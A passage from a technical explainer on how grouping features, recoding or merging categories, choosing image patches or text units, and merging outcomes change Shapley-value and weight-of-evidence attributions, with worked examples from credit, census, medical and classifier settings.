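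A dataset on superconductors, whose 81 features depend more strongly on each other, showed the same pattern with larger numbers. The largest difference in predicted critical temperature was 2.8 degrees. As the groups became coarser, the largest total difference in group scores fell from 7.2 to 2.5, while the largest total difference in individual scores stayed between 11.1 and 11.3.

Part of this improvement would occur with any grouping. If all features formed one group, its score would be the output minus the baseline, so explanations would typically differ no more than the predictions do. The experiments did not include random groups of the same sizes, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from grouping by dependence and how much from having fewer scores.

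Grouping also changed the ranking of features in the credit data. The client's credit limit scored higher than any of the six monthly bill amounts, but lower than the six together. Someone who read only the individual scores could conclude that the credit limit mattered more than the bills.

### Grouping by meaning

Analysts can instead group features that describe the same thing. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) gives examples from finance: late payments of different lengths, car accidents of different severity, and the number of transactions on an account on different days. Its argument is about how a company records the data, and it holds whether or not the features are correlated.

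One lender might store the number of payments under three months late (x₁) and the number over three months late (x₂). Another might store the total number of late payments (t) and x₂. Both versions contain the same information, so Chen and colleagues require late payments as a whole to get the same score in each. In their example, the probability of default is a steep S-shaped function of −10 + x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, where x₃ is another feature. In the second version, this sum becomes −10 + t + x₂ + x₃.

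In their example, x₁ = 0, x₂ = 40 and x₃ = 20, and every feature has a baseline of zero. In the first version, x₂ or x₃ alone is enough to bring the probability close to 1, so each gets a Shapley value of about 1/2 and x₁ gets 0. In the second version, t is also 40, and any one of the three features is enough, so each gets about 1/3. The summed score of late payments rises from about 1/2 to about 2/3 because the same information is encoded differently.

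The group Shapley value is 1/2 in both versions. Chen and colleagues prove that no reversible recoding within a group can change it, because the group enters all at once and the model's output is the same under either coding. Summed integrated gradients also stay the same when the recoding uses only addition and multiplication by constants, as it does here. Summed Shapley values can change even under such a recoding.

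The two ways of grouping can divide the features differently. At the lowest cutoff in the credit card data, Miroshnikov's procedure put the six monthly repayment records into three separate pairs. A lender would probably call all six "payment history". Grouping by meaning produces names that an applicant can understand, but payment history may still be correlated with other groups, such as card balances, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee stable scores. Grouping by dependence comes closer to meeting the theorem's condition, but it may join features with no obvious common name.

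### What a group can hide

A stable group score can hide which feature in the group a model uses. This is harmless when the features are two measures of income, but not when a lender groups marital status with having a joint bank account, because the score may be the same whether the model uses marital status or only the bank account. Removing marital status before training, as the researchers did with the credit card data, stops the model from using it directly but leaves any features that can stand in for it.

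Large effects can also cancel within a group. In the model 10(x₁ − x₂), the pair's group score is near zero for almost every applicant, so the pair looks unimportant. But an error of 0.5 in either feature would change the output by 5.

One reply is to report each member's score as well as the group's. With marginal filling, the Owen value is zero for any feature the model ignores, so it would distinguish the cautious bank from the bank that ignores collateral. These scores can change when the lender retrains the model, but an auditor may need to see that change, because the new model may use marital status when the old one did not. Conditional filling would not show whether the model uses marital status, since it can give a nonzero score to a feature the model never uses.

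Another option is to leave a sensitive feature ungrouped, as Jullum and colleagues suggest for features of special interest. But if marital status and the joint account are in separate groups, the groups are no longer independent. Retraining can then shift the model's reliance from one feature to the other, and both attribution scores may change even if the predictions barely do.

No choice of groups avoids this conflict. A stable score must be nearly the same for any two models that make nearly the same predictions for real people, even if only one of them uses marital status, so it cannot show which one does.

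## How much do explanations change when the same input is divided differently?

Joining two features into a group does not alter the record that the model receives, but replacing an exact age with an age band, or combining two racial categories, can. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) measured how such changes affect Shapley values for models trained on US census data.

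### Merging the values of one feature

Suppose a model approves every applicant aged 40 or over and rejects everyone else. Applicants are 30, 40, 50 or 60 years old in equal numbers, so the baseline is 3/4. Age gets a score of −3/4 for a 30-year-old and +1/4 for a 40-year-old.

An analyst now sorts the ages into two bands, 30 to 40 and 50 to 60. The model still takes a single number, so the analyst enters the median of each band, 35 or 55. The model rejects both applicants in the younger band, the baseline falls to 1/2, and age gets an attribution of −1/2 for each of them. Only the baseline has changed for the 30-year-old, but the output has also changed for the 40-year-old. The 40-year-old's explanation is therefore for a rejection that the model did not make when it used the exact age.

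Joining features changes only the list of units among which the difference between the baseline and the output for the full record is divided. The baseline and the output stay the same. If the analyst instead retrains the model on the bands, the scores describe a different model, which cannot distinguish a 30-year-old from a 40-year-old.

Hwang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on 2018 data from Virginia. The ACS Income dataset has 46,144 records with 8 features each, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. ACS Public Coverage has 25,524 records with 16 features each, and the task is to predict whether a person has public health insurance. The researchers trained their models with XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees.

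Hwang and colleagues' clearest example keeps the model fixed. For one person in the income data, age was the most important feature, with a score of 0.99. They then divided the range of ages into 12 bands of equal width and replaced the person's age with the median of its band. The score fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place. (Another passage of the paper gives the first score as −0.59, so the ranks are more reliable than the scores.) In a similar case from the insurance data, banding made the score for a 22-year-old's age negligible. They attribute this to 22 being an unusually low age, while the band that contains it is ordinary.

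The largest changes come from tests in which researchers retrained the model on each new version of the data. When they divided age into 5 or 10 bands in the income data, its rank shifted by as many as 20 places for some people. The dataset has only 8 features, so the ranking must count the separate yes/no columns of features such as occupation. For people whose top-ranked feature had been age, it often fell three to five places.

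Some of these shifts come from changes in the model rather than from the explanation method. A model that receives only five age bands has less information about age, so a lower score for age may describe that model accurately. Consistent with this, the average score of age rose as the number of bands increased. Retraining on the same data can also move credit between correlated features, and Hwang and colleagues do not report how far the ranks move from retraining alone. The example with the fixed model is therefore better evidence about explanations, although it concerns one person.

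Regrouping the racial categories gave more extreme results. The original categories were White, Black, Asian and Other. Merging the White category with either the Black or the Asian category reduced the importance score for race to nearly zero in some tests. For at least 98 percent of people, the scores after such a merger still added up to the model's original decision, so checking the total would rarely reveal the change.

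It is unclear whether Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed in these tests. They say they did when describing their setup, but later say that the model always trains on the transformed data. A fixed model would also need a rule for turning "White or Black" back into an input it accepts. They give such a rule for age, using the median of the band, but not for race.

Merging categories can have this effect even if the model treats everyone as before. Suppose race raises the predicted chance of approval by 3 percentage points for group P, and lowers it by 9 points for group Q and 3 points for group R. The groups make up 70, 20 and 10 percent of applicants, so the effects average to zero. The average size of race's score, ignoring its sign, is 4.2 points. If P and Q become one category whose score is the average over its members, 90 percent of applicants get a score of +0.33 and the average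 size falls to 0.6 points. The explanation no longer shows the 9-point penalty for group Q, though the model still applies it.

Hwang and colleagues also show that an organization could choose its categories deliberately to make a protected feature look unimportant to an auditor.

### One category stored as several columns

Software often stores a category as several yes/no columns, which is called one-hot encoding. A person's race, for example, might become four columns, one containing a 1 and the others 0. A variant called dummy encoding leaves out one column, because the others already determine it.

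Explanations can be strange when one feature is split into several columns and each column gets its own score. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a medical model with the columns "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no". The explanation might count the same fact in a patient's favor twice, once as being a non-smoker and once as not being a smoker. To get one score for race, Hwang and colleagues add up the scores of the race columns.

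Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, argue that adding up the Shapley values of the columns that encode a category is generally wrong, and that analysts should score the columns as one group. They prove that the group's Shapley value equals the value the category would have had as a single input. The sum can change with the encoding because it also uses sets in which only some of the columns are known.

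For example, suppose a bank lends only to applicants who have a high income and own their home. Half of all applicants have a high income. At every income level, half own their home, a quarter rent and a quarter have some other arrangement. The table gives the Shapley values for an applicant who has a high income and owns a home, under the conditional value function, which Amoukou and colleagues use.

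| How the data store home status | Score of income | Total score of home status |
|---|---|---|
| One category | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Columns for own, rent and other | 0.410 | 0.340 |
| Columns for own and rent | 0.389 | 0.361 |
| Columns for rent and other | 0.361 | 0.389 |

The bank's rule and the applicant are the same in every row, but income ranks above home status in two rows and below it in one. Learning that someone does not rent raises the probability of ownership from 1/2 to 2/3, so knowing some of the columns counts as partly knowing the category, by an amount that depends on which columns exist. Scoring the columns as one group gives 0.375 for both features in every row.

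Amoukou and colleagues found larger differences in a simulation. Their model multiplied three numerical features by coefficients that depended on a category with three values. For one record, the category's summed score had different signs under one-hot and dummy encoding. In 1,000 new records, summing often produced very large errors, which were worse with dummy encoding than with one-hot encoding.

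Amoukou and colleagues also compared summed and group scores on real data, using a census dataset and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The model predicted income from marital status, type of employer, race and education. For 5,000 people, switching from summed to group scores changed the ranking of the four features in 10 percent of cases. Education went from important to unimportant in the overall ranking. They note that the difference could be larger or smaller in other data.

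Marginal value functions do not remove the problem in general, although they would in the home ownership example if the model used only the "own" column. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it a common misconception that the columns' scores can be added up to get the category's score. It recommends Owen values with each category's columns as a group, because these do add up to the score of the original category.

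The faithfulness argument for summed values is weak here because no applicant can change one column without changing another, which makes a single column a poor choice of smallest unit. Summing also makes the results on race harder to interpret. Hwang and colleagues reduced the number of columns when they merged racial categories, and this alone may have changed the total for race.

Amoukou and colleagues use the same approach for numerical features. They divide each feature into ten bands containing equal numbers of records, store the bands as yes/no columns and score the columns as one group. They take figures from earlier work on how banding affects the rate at which a random forest wrongly ranks a negative case above a positive one. The effect varies widely. In data on spam email, the error rate rose from 1 percent to 14 percent with two bands per feature but only to 2 percent with ten.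 In one dataset on heart disease, it stayed at 10 percent with any number of bands.

### Dividing an image into superpixels

A superpixel is a patch of neighboring pixels that an attribution method treats as one unit. Dividing a picture into superpixels groups features without merging values, so the model still receives the original picture. But the analyst has to decide where the patches begin and end.

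The simplest way to divide an image is into a grid of rectangles, which may cut an object in half. SLIC, a standard algorithm, groups pixels that are close together and similar in color. Its groups follow visible edges better than a grid does, but they can still split a multicolored object or join an object to a background of the same color.

Zhou and colleagues propose a third division as part of O-Shap, their method for computing Owen values on images. They want the patches in a hierarchy to be consistent, so that if the model recognizes a category in a small patch, it also recognizes it in every larger patch that contains the small one. A grid can violate this condition. For example, the model may recognize a dog's face in one square but not in a larger square around it, because the larger square contains too much clutter.

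To build their own patches, they first trace edges in the picture. They then run the model on each patch with the rest of the picture masked, and merge neighboring patches that get similar scores. They repeat this until the whole picture is one patch.

The proof that this procedure satisfies the condition assumes that a merged patch scores about the average of its parts. Neural networks need not behave this way. For example, suppose a model detects whether a picture contains exactly one person. If two neighboring patches each show one person, each scores 1 and the procedure merges them, but the merged patch scores 0. Later merges are also a problem, because the procedure keeps going until only one patch is left and eventually combines patches with very different scores. However, a hierarchy that fails the condition can still have valid Owen values. Even on a grid, the Owen values of the small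 patches add up to those of the larger ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested O-Shap on one table of census data and five image datasets: brain scans, two sets of everyday photographs from ImageNet, celebrity faces, and scenes with several objects. They compared the grid, SLIC and their own patches directly only in heatmaps for six example pictures. O-Shap's scores follow the objects most closely in these heatmaps, but this is weak evidence because there are only six pictures and the method's developers chose them.

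The numerical comparison tests O-Shap against other attribution methods, including ordinary SHAP and h-SHAP, an earlier hierarchical method with fixed patches. It uses ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs with 50 categories and an outline of each object. Higher numbers in the table are better.

| Measure | O-Shap | SHAP | h-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline | 0.338 | 0.278 | 0.225 |
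| Concentration of the scores on the object | 0.569 | 0.566 | 0.478 |
| Match with a box around the object | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.494 |

O-Shap clearly leads only on the first measure, and SHAP does much better on the third. Because the methods differ in more than their patches, the numbers do not show how much the patches contributed.

All three measures also reward attribution scores that fall on the object, even when the model relies on something else. If a model recognizes a boat mainly by the water around it, a correct explanation would score badly. Patches that follow edges have an advantage on such measures whatever the model does. Zhou and colleagues list another measure, of how predictions change when parts of the picture change, but their results table omits it.

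The number of patches matters as well as their shape. Many methods estimate scores by hiding random sets of patches and observing the output, and smaller patches often make the results worse. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) explains this with information theory. In its framework, an explanation identifies which k of the d patches matter, and the number of bits required is log₂ of the number of possible choices. Each run of the model supplies a limited amount of information. If the explanation requires more bits than the runs can supply, no method can recover it reliably.

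If 5 of 50 patches matter, identifying them takes about 21 bits. If the analyst cuts every patch into ten, 50 of 500 may matter, and identifying those takes about 230 bits. If each run supplies at most half a bit, the minimum number of runs rises from about 42 to 460. The theory assumes that patches contribute additively and treats any interaction between them as noise, so it is a rough guide to how many more runs smaller patches require in a real network. It does show that two explanations with different patches can disagree because of poor estimates, even where the exact scores would agree.

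### Tokens, words and sentences

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An analyst can score tokens or larger units such as words, sentences or passages. Suppose a model answers a question correctly only if it sees three particular words, two in one sentence and one in another. Scoring sentences instead of words then lowers the first sentence's score, just as grouping lowered the score of finances at the cautious bank.

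Few studies measure how much the choice of unit matters for language models, because most change the attribution method along with the unit. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) includes a small test that is an exception. The paper's system traces a statement in a chatbot's answer back through the conversation to the messages it came from. At each step, it scores units of earlier text, gives each message the score of its highest-scoring unit, and continues from the top messages.

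The researchers ran the system on Llama-3.1-8B with three attribution methods, using first words and then sentences as units. They tested 62 statements from ten conversations in one dataset and 60 from ten conversations in another, TauBench. They compared the traced links with reference links that language models had produced and people had partly checked. Edge F1 combines the share of traced links that are correct with the share of correct links that the system finds. Source recall is the share of original sources that the system finds. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

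| Attribution method | Better unit | Size of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | Sentences | Edge F1 higher by 0.16 in the first dataset and 0.13 in TauBench |
| AT2 (learned weights on attention) | Sentences in the first dataset, mixed in TauBench | Edge F1 higher by 0.11 and source recall by 0.15 in the first dataset |
| AttnTrace (repeated samples of the text) | Words | Edge F1 higher by 0.07 and source recall by 0.28 in TauBench |

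Attention measures how much weight the model puts on each earlier token, and it often peaks on punctuation and common words. Tang and colleagues suggest that using sentences as units averages out these peaks, while with words as units a single peak can determine the score of a whole message. AttnTrace instead runs the model on random samples of the text. Smaller units give it finer control over what each sample contains but make it much slower.

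With about 60 statements per dataset, the smaller differences could be due to chance. None of the three methods computes Shapley values, so the results do not test the gap formula. But the reversal between methods is a reason not to expect one unit to be best for every method.

Other comparisons are harder to interpret because they change the method along with the units. *TokenShapley* (2025) reports that a token-level method found the right source for 82 percent of 197 examples, compared with 70 percent for a sentence-level method, and concludes that tokens work better for this dataset. But the token-level method computed Shapley values from the model's internal states, while the sentence-level one measured how similar two texts were, so the difference may come from the methods instead of the units. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) has the same limitation.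 It finds that its method, which scores units down to phrases or words, identifies influential text better than two other methods.

Researchers who score tokens but report scores for larger units must also choose how to combine the token scores. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds the Shapley values of a word's pieces. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores over each sentence. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adds only the positive scores in each segment. Tang and colleagues, who combine sentences into messages, give each message the highest score among its sentences. These rules can rank the same sentences differently, as in the following invented example.

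| Token scores in the sentence | Sum | Average | Sum of positive scores | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, −0.6, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.025 | **0.7** | **0.7** |
| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | **0.2** | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 six times | **0.6** | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Each sentence ranks first under at least one rule. Only summing the scores preserves efficiency. Averaging them favors short sentences, and counting only positive scores leaves out evidence against the prediction.

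Scoring larger units directly avoids this choice and saves computation. *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Pattern Prediction and Safety Interventions* (2025) explains predictions made from crash reports of about 500 tokens. It does not use tokens as units because scoring them takes too much computation and because removing single tokens can change the meaning of what remains. The method splits the text at punctuation marks and then uses GPT-4o, a language model, to sort the pieces into labeled groups.

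*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) also uses a language model to divide written instructions, but it divides computer code with a parser, a program that identifies the code's statements. This might turn 200 tokens into 8 units. The researchers test the method by inserting irrelevant sentences and checking whether those sentences get scores near zero. They compare the results with random scores rather than token-level scores, so the test can show that the units work, but not that they work better than tokens.

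An attribution method must also choose a unit for the answer. One method in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes whole sentences from the prompt and measures how probable the exact words of the original answer remain. If the model would now express the same idea in different words, that probability drops sharply, and the removed sentence is credited for affecting the wording rather than the content. The software engineering method avoids part of this problem by comparing whole answers for similarity, so differently worded answers with the same meaning count as nearly the same outcome.

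## Why does the weight of evidence change when outcomes are merged?

Merging a model's outcomes, like merging its inputs, can change an attribution. For example, a fever can count as evidence for or against flu, compared with all other diseases taken together, depending on how common each of those other diseases is. This can happen even if the patient and how often each disease causes a fever stay the same.

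### How Good defined the weight of evidence

I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing on breaking codes during the Second World War. The codebreakers had to add up many small clues for and against a guess, and Turing named a unit for measuring them, the ban. In *Weight of Evidence* (1985), Good derives the measure from three requirements. The weight that evidence E gives to a hypothesis H should depend only on how probable E is if H is true and how probable it is if H is false. The final probability of H should depend only on this weight and on the initial probability of H. Finally, the weights of successive pieces of evidence should add up. Apart from the choice of logarithm, only one formula meets all three requirements:

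W(H : E) = log [ P(E | H) / P(E | not H) ]

By Bayes' rule, this is also the amount that E adds to the log-odds of H.

Good illustrates the formula with a die that is either fair or loaded so that it lands on 6 a third of the time. A 6 is twice as probable with the loaded die, so it has a weight of log 2, or 0.69, in favor of loading. Rolling anything other than a 6 has a probability of 2/3 with the loaded die and 5/6 with the fair one, so its weight is −0.22.

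The chain rule, W(H : E and F) = W(H : E) + W(H : F | E), adds the weight of the first piece of evidence to the weight of the second given the first. Once we know which die it is, earlier rolls don't change the probabilities of later ones, so the weight each roll adds doesn't depend on the others. Three sixes and five other numbers have a total weight of 3 × 0.69 − 5 × 0.22, or about 0.96.

This shortcut usually works only if H and its negation are both simple hypotheses, meaning that each fixes the probability of every result, as Herman Rubin pointed out to Good. "The die is fair" is simple, but "the die is not fair" isn't, because it covers dice loaded in many different ways.

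Good also explains why the increase in a hypothesis's probability is a poor measure of support. Increases from 1/2 to 3/4 and from 3/4 to 1 are both 25 percentage points, but the first triples the odds, while the second makes the hypothesis certain. Attributions on a probability scale, such as the 12 percentage points in the loan example, treat the two increases as equal.

### Merging the alternatives

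Suppose a patient has flu, pneumonia or a cold. Half of flu patients have a fever, as do 90 percent of pneumonia patients and 10 percent of people with colds. To find the weight of a fever for flu, we need the probability of a fever in a patient who does not have flu. This depends on how many of those patients have pneumonia and how many have colds. Let A stand for flu, B for pneumonia and C for a cold, and let w be the share of pneumonia among patients without flu. Then

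P(E | not A) = w × P(E | B) + (1 − w) × P(E | C)

The table gives the result for three clinics that see different patients.

| Pneumonia patients for each cold patient | Probability of fever without flu | Weight of a fever for flu |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.82 | −0.49 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.18 | +1.02 |

A fever is evidence against flu where pneumonia is common and evidence for flu where colds are common. Its weight could be anywhere between −0.59 and +1.61, depending on the mix of pneumonia and colds. The mix would not matter if fever were equally common in both. The weight does not depend on how common flu itself is, so the formula still meets Good's requirements.

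*A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* (Sevilla, 2021) describes how the weight of evidence depends on the relative prior probabilities of the hypotheses being merged. Bayes' rule seems to separate subjective prior probabilities from an objective update, so researchers can report how strongly their data favor each hypothesis and let readers supply their own priors. Sevilla's example is the origin of COVID-19, which might have been a laboratory accident, natural transmission from animals or a bioweapon. A researcher can report a likelihood for each of the three, but no single number can summarize the evidence for one of them against the other two combined, because readers may disagree about the relative probabilities of those two.

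Merging can also reverse the direction of the evidence when it widens the hypothesis. In the discussion printed with Good's paper, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld considers two trials that each give 0 or 1 with equal probability but match 10 percent of the time. If the first trial gives 1, the probability that both trials give 1 rises from 0.05 to 0.10, a weight of +0.75. Merging that outcome with a 0 followed by a 1 produces the wider hypothesis that the second trial gives 1. The probability of this hypothesis falls from 0.50 to 0.10, a weight of −2.20.

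Seidenfeld objected that the two hypotheses are equivalent once we know the first result, so it seems incoherent for that result to support one and undermine the other. Good replied that they were not equivalent beforehand and had different initial odds. Each weight measures the change in a hypothesis's log-odds, and adding it to the initial log-odds gives the same final odds of 1 to 9 for both hypotheses.

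### When independent evidence interacts

Merging outcomes can also make two unrelated pieces of evidence depend on each other. Suppose flu, pneumonia and a cold are equally likely. A clear chest X-ray divides the odds of pneumonia relative to the other two diseases by 100. A negative swab does the same for a cold. Given the disease, the two test results are independent.

Either result alone has little effect on the odds of flu against the other two diseases together. A clear X-ray nearly eliminates pneumonia but leaves the cold as likely as flu, so the odds of flu rise only from 1/2 to about 1. The weight is log(1/0.505), or 0.68, and the swab alone has the same weight. With both results, the odds rise to 50 and the weight is log 100, or 4.61.

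| Order | Weight of the X-ray | Weight of the swab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray first | 0.68 | 3.92 | 4.61 |
| Swab first | 3.92 | 0.68 | 4.61 |

The result that comes second gets most of the weight because it rules out the last plausible alternative to flu. Adding the two separate weights would give only 1.37, and the doctor would put the probability of flu at 66 percent instead of 98 percent.

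In general, let w again be the share of pneumonia among patients without flu. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the X-ray result with pneumonia and with a cold, and let q₁ and q₂ be the same probabilities for the swab result. Among patients without flu, the probability of getting both results differs from the product of their separate probabilities by

w (1 − w) (p₁ − p₂) (q₁ − q₂)

Among patients with pneumonia or a cold, the two results are independent only if at least one of them is equally probable with either disease. If one result is more probable with pneumonia and the other with a cold, they occur together less often in these patients than independence would predict, so together they are stronger evidence for flu than the sum of their weights. If both are more probable with the same disease, they occur together more often than independence would predict, and their combined evidence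 is weaker than the sum.

### The same numbers in a neural network

Many neural networks that sort inputs into classes end with a softmax layer. The network computes a score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over all classes j

The log-odds between two classes are the difference between their scores. If the scores are weighted sums of the features in the last layer, the log-odds between two classes are also a weighted sum, and each feature has a fixed effect. The one-versus-rest log-odds, which compare one class with all the others combined, are

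z_A − log Σ exp(z_j), summed over every class j except A

The logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms for each feature, so the effect of one feature can depend on another.

The two medical tests can be features of such a network. Let x₁ be 1 for a clear X-ray and x₂ be 1 for a negative swab, with both 0 at the baseline. The scores are 0 for flu, −4.61x₁ for pneumonia and −4.61x₂ for a cold. The table gives the Shapley values of the two features for a patient with both results.

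| Comparison | X-ray | Swab |
|---|---|---|
| Flu against pneumonia | 4.61 | 0 |
| Flu against a cold | 0 | 4.61 |
| Flu or pneumonia against a cold | −0.68 | 4.61 |
| Flu against pneumonia and a cold together | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Only the comparison of flu with both other diseases involves an interaction. In that comparison, each Shapley value is the average of 0.68 and 3.92. Merging flu and pneumonia creates no interaction because the swab result affects both equally. The X-ray counts slightly against the merged pair because it nearly rules out one of the two diseases.

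The equal scores of 2.30 don't show what each test does. A network in which each result divided the odds of both rival diseases by ten would give the same two scores. Each test in that network would have the same effect in either order, whereas in the original network neither result is strong evidence for flu without the other. The example of the two banks has the same problem, because different rules produce identical Shapley values.

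Explaining only one class's score does not solve the problem. The score for flu is always 0 in this network, so both features would get an attribution of 0 even though the probability of flu rises from 33 to 98 percent. Adding the same amount to every class's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Another network could add 4.61x₁ to all three scores and give the same probabilities, but the X-ray's attribution for flu would rise from 0 to 4.61. Such changes do not affect the log-odds between classes.

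With more classes, merging outcomes can also make the attributions depend on how the features are grouped. Suppose bronchitis is a fourth possible disease, again with equal prior probabilities, and a third test divides its odds by 100. The first result to arrive adds 0.40 to the log-odds of flu against the rest, the second adds 0.68, and the third adds 3.53. As with the features at the cautious bank, most of the effect comes when the set is complete. The Shapley values of any two results sum to 3.07, but merging those two into one unit lowers their score to 2.64. If we compare flu with one disease at a time, grouping the tests makes no difference.

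### Jaynes on more than two hypotheses

The physicist E. T. Jaynes had analyzed a similar problem in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter of his book *Probability Theory*. Ten of a factory's eleven machines each produce one defective widget in six, and the eleventh produces one in three. An inspector tests widgets from a randomly chosen box without knowing which machine filled it. Each defective widget doubles the odds that the box came from the worse machine, whatever the earlier tests showed. The weights therefore add up as they do for Good's die.

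If the first fifty widgets are all defective, this calculation makes the inspector almost certain that the box came from the worse machine. But a machine that produces one defective widget in three would hardly ever produce fifty defective ones in a row. Jaynes therefore adds a third hypothesis, with a prior probability of one in a million, that something has gone badly wrong and 99 percent of the widgets are defective. After ten or eleven defective widgets in a row, this hypothesis becomes the most probable. The probability of the one-in-three machine rises until about the seventh widget and then falls, even though every widget tested is defective.

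Successive defective widgets also carry different weights for the breakdown hypothesis. *Elementary hypothesis testing*, an online set of solutions to Jaynes's exercises, works through the first two widgets. If there is no breakdown, the first widget has a 2/11 chance of being defective, averaged over the two kinds of machine. A defective widget makes the worse machine more likely, so the chance for the second widget rises to 7/36. The weight for a breakdown is therefore 1.69 for the first widget and 1.63 for the second, and it eventually falls to 1.09. The second medical test, by contrast, was stronger evidence than the first, because the two tests ruled out different diseases, while the defective widgets all count against the same alternative, the better machines.

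Jaynes also states a general limit as an exercise. Suppose exactly one of three or more hypotheses is true. If the pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis, and also given its negation, then at most one piece can change the probability of any particular hypothesis.

For three hypotheses and two pieces of evidence, the formula for merged diseases gives a short proof that at least one of the pieces is not evidence for any hypothesis. The negation of each hypothesis merges the other two, so at least one piece of evidence must be equally probable under both of those. There are three such pairs of hypotheses but only two pieces of evidence, so one piece must be equally probable within two different pairs, and therefore under all three hypotheses. The online solutions extend the argument to any number of hypotheses and to evidence with many possible values.

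This result had practical consequences for early artificial intelligence. Duda, Hart and Nilsson had proposed that rule-based systems use independence assumptions to update the probabilities of several hypotheses. In 1981, Pednault, Zucker and Muresan claimed to prove that evidence cannot change the probabilities at all under these assumptions. Clark Glymour refuted this in *Independence assumptions and Bayesian updating* (1985) with a counterexample in which one piece of evidence was compatible with only one hypothesis. Johnson then showed, in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (1985), that the claim fails even if such cases are excluded. Jaynes's version avoids these counterexamples because it allows one piece of evidence to have an effect.

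Jaynes did not regard the failure of independence as a defect, because treating every widget as separate evidence about a breakdown would ignore what the earlier widgets showed about the two kinds of machine. He also pointed out that the weights still add up when any two hypotheses are compared on their own. An inspector could compare every hypothesis with one standard alternative and get the other comparisons by subtraction. But to find the probability of one hypothesis against all the others, the inspector would also need the prior probabilities of the others.

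### Is it a paradox?

Several commenters on Sevilla's post thought the word "paradox" was too strong. One argued that an update on "not A" is undefined until someone specifies the relative probabilities of B and C. On this view, Bayes' rule is consistent, because anyone who keeps the same priors will reach the same final probability of A whether or not they merge B and C.

Sevilla had run into the problem while developing a method for explaining Bayesian networks. The method initially added the likelihoods of the merged outcomes. The same commenter called this a common error in applying Bayes' rule, since the likelihoods should be averaged. In the fever example, if a fever had a probability of 0.5 with every disease, it would be useless for telling them apart. But adding the probabilities for pneumonia and a cold would give 1, so the fever would count against flu with a weight of −0.69.

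Sevilla accepted the correction and concluded that beliefs and updates require different summaries, because merging outcomes means adding their probabilities but averaging their likelihoods. Sevilla still found it disturbing that the average depends on the reader's priors, and suggested equal weights for B and C as a practical compromise that would give everyone the same number. This works for one piece of evidence if B and C start out equally likely, but the first update usually makes them unequal. For the X-ray and the swab, using equal weights at both steps gives the incorrect 66 percent.

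Another possible rule is to merge only outcomes under which the evidence is equally probable. Sevilla considered this too strict if it has to hold for every way of dividing an outcome. We could always divide "not flu" into "not flu, with a fever" and "not flu, without a fever", and a fever would then have a probability of 1 in one part and 0 in the other. We therefore have to decide which divisions are sensible before we can apply the rule.

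Another commenter gave a simpler example, in which a coin is either fair or always lands on one side. Seeing heads is evidence against fairness if the only alternative is a coin that always lands heads, but it proves the coin is fair if the only alternative is one that always lands tails. The commenter concluded that evidence only favors one hypothesis over another and never supports a hypothesis by itself.

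The commenters are right that the mathematics contains no contradiction. Sevilla's practical concern remains, because a published weight for "A against the rest" is of little use to a reader with different priors for the rest. Rubin had raised a version of this objection with Good, saying that the probability of evidence is not well defined for a composite hypothesis. Good replied that a Bayesian assumes it has a definite value. That assumption is enough for one person's calculation, but the value can still differ from person to person. Reporting a likelihood for each outcome avoids the problem, as long as the list of outcomes is short enough to read.

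Merging outcomes can also change the result when analysts combine the opinions of several experts. Sevilla discusses an example by Alex Mennen in which three experts assign odds of 2:1:1, 1:2:1 and 1:1:2 to outcomes A, B and C. Averaging the logarithms of their odds gives A a probability of 33.3 percent. If each expert first merges B and C, the same method gives 32.5 percent. Sevilla initially attributed the difference to the merging. Mennen replied that the cause was the experts' disagreement about how likely B is relative to C if A is false, which merging hides, and Sevilla agreed.

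### Explaining a classifier by ruling out classes

When there are many classes, comparing one with all the others can also produce an unhelpful explanation. To use an example from *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, a list of symptoms that favor one disease over 999 others is unlikely to help a doctor. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore divide the explanation into steps, each of which compares two sets of classes. Their example in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* first explains why a model favored viral over bacterial diseases, then why it favored flu over other viral diseases.

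If the classes have a natural hierarchy, the method follows it to decide which ones to rule out at each step. Otherwise, it looks for the split that maximizes the total weight of evidence minus a penalty for sets much larger or smaller than half of the remaining classes. If each split roughly halves the remaining classes, narrowing 1,000 classes to one takes about ten steps. Users see the prior log-odds of the two sets, the weight of each feature or group of features, and the total weight.

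This procedure makes the comparison explicit, but the weights still depend on the relative probabilities of the classes within each set, and a user sees only the odds of one set against the other. Searching for the largest weight also favors comparisons in which the evidence looks strong. For the patient with a clear X-ray and a negative swab, the search would compare flu with the other two diseases together, which gives a total weight of 4.61. Separating flu and pneumonia from a cold would give only 3.92, and both splits have the same size penalty.

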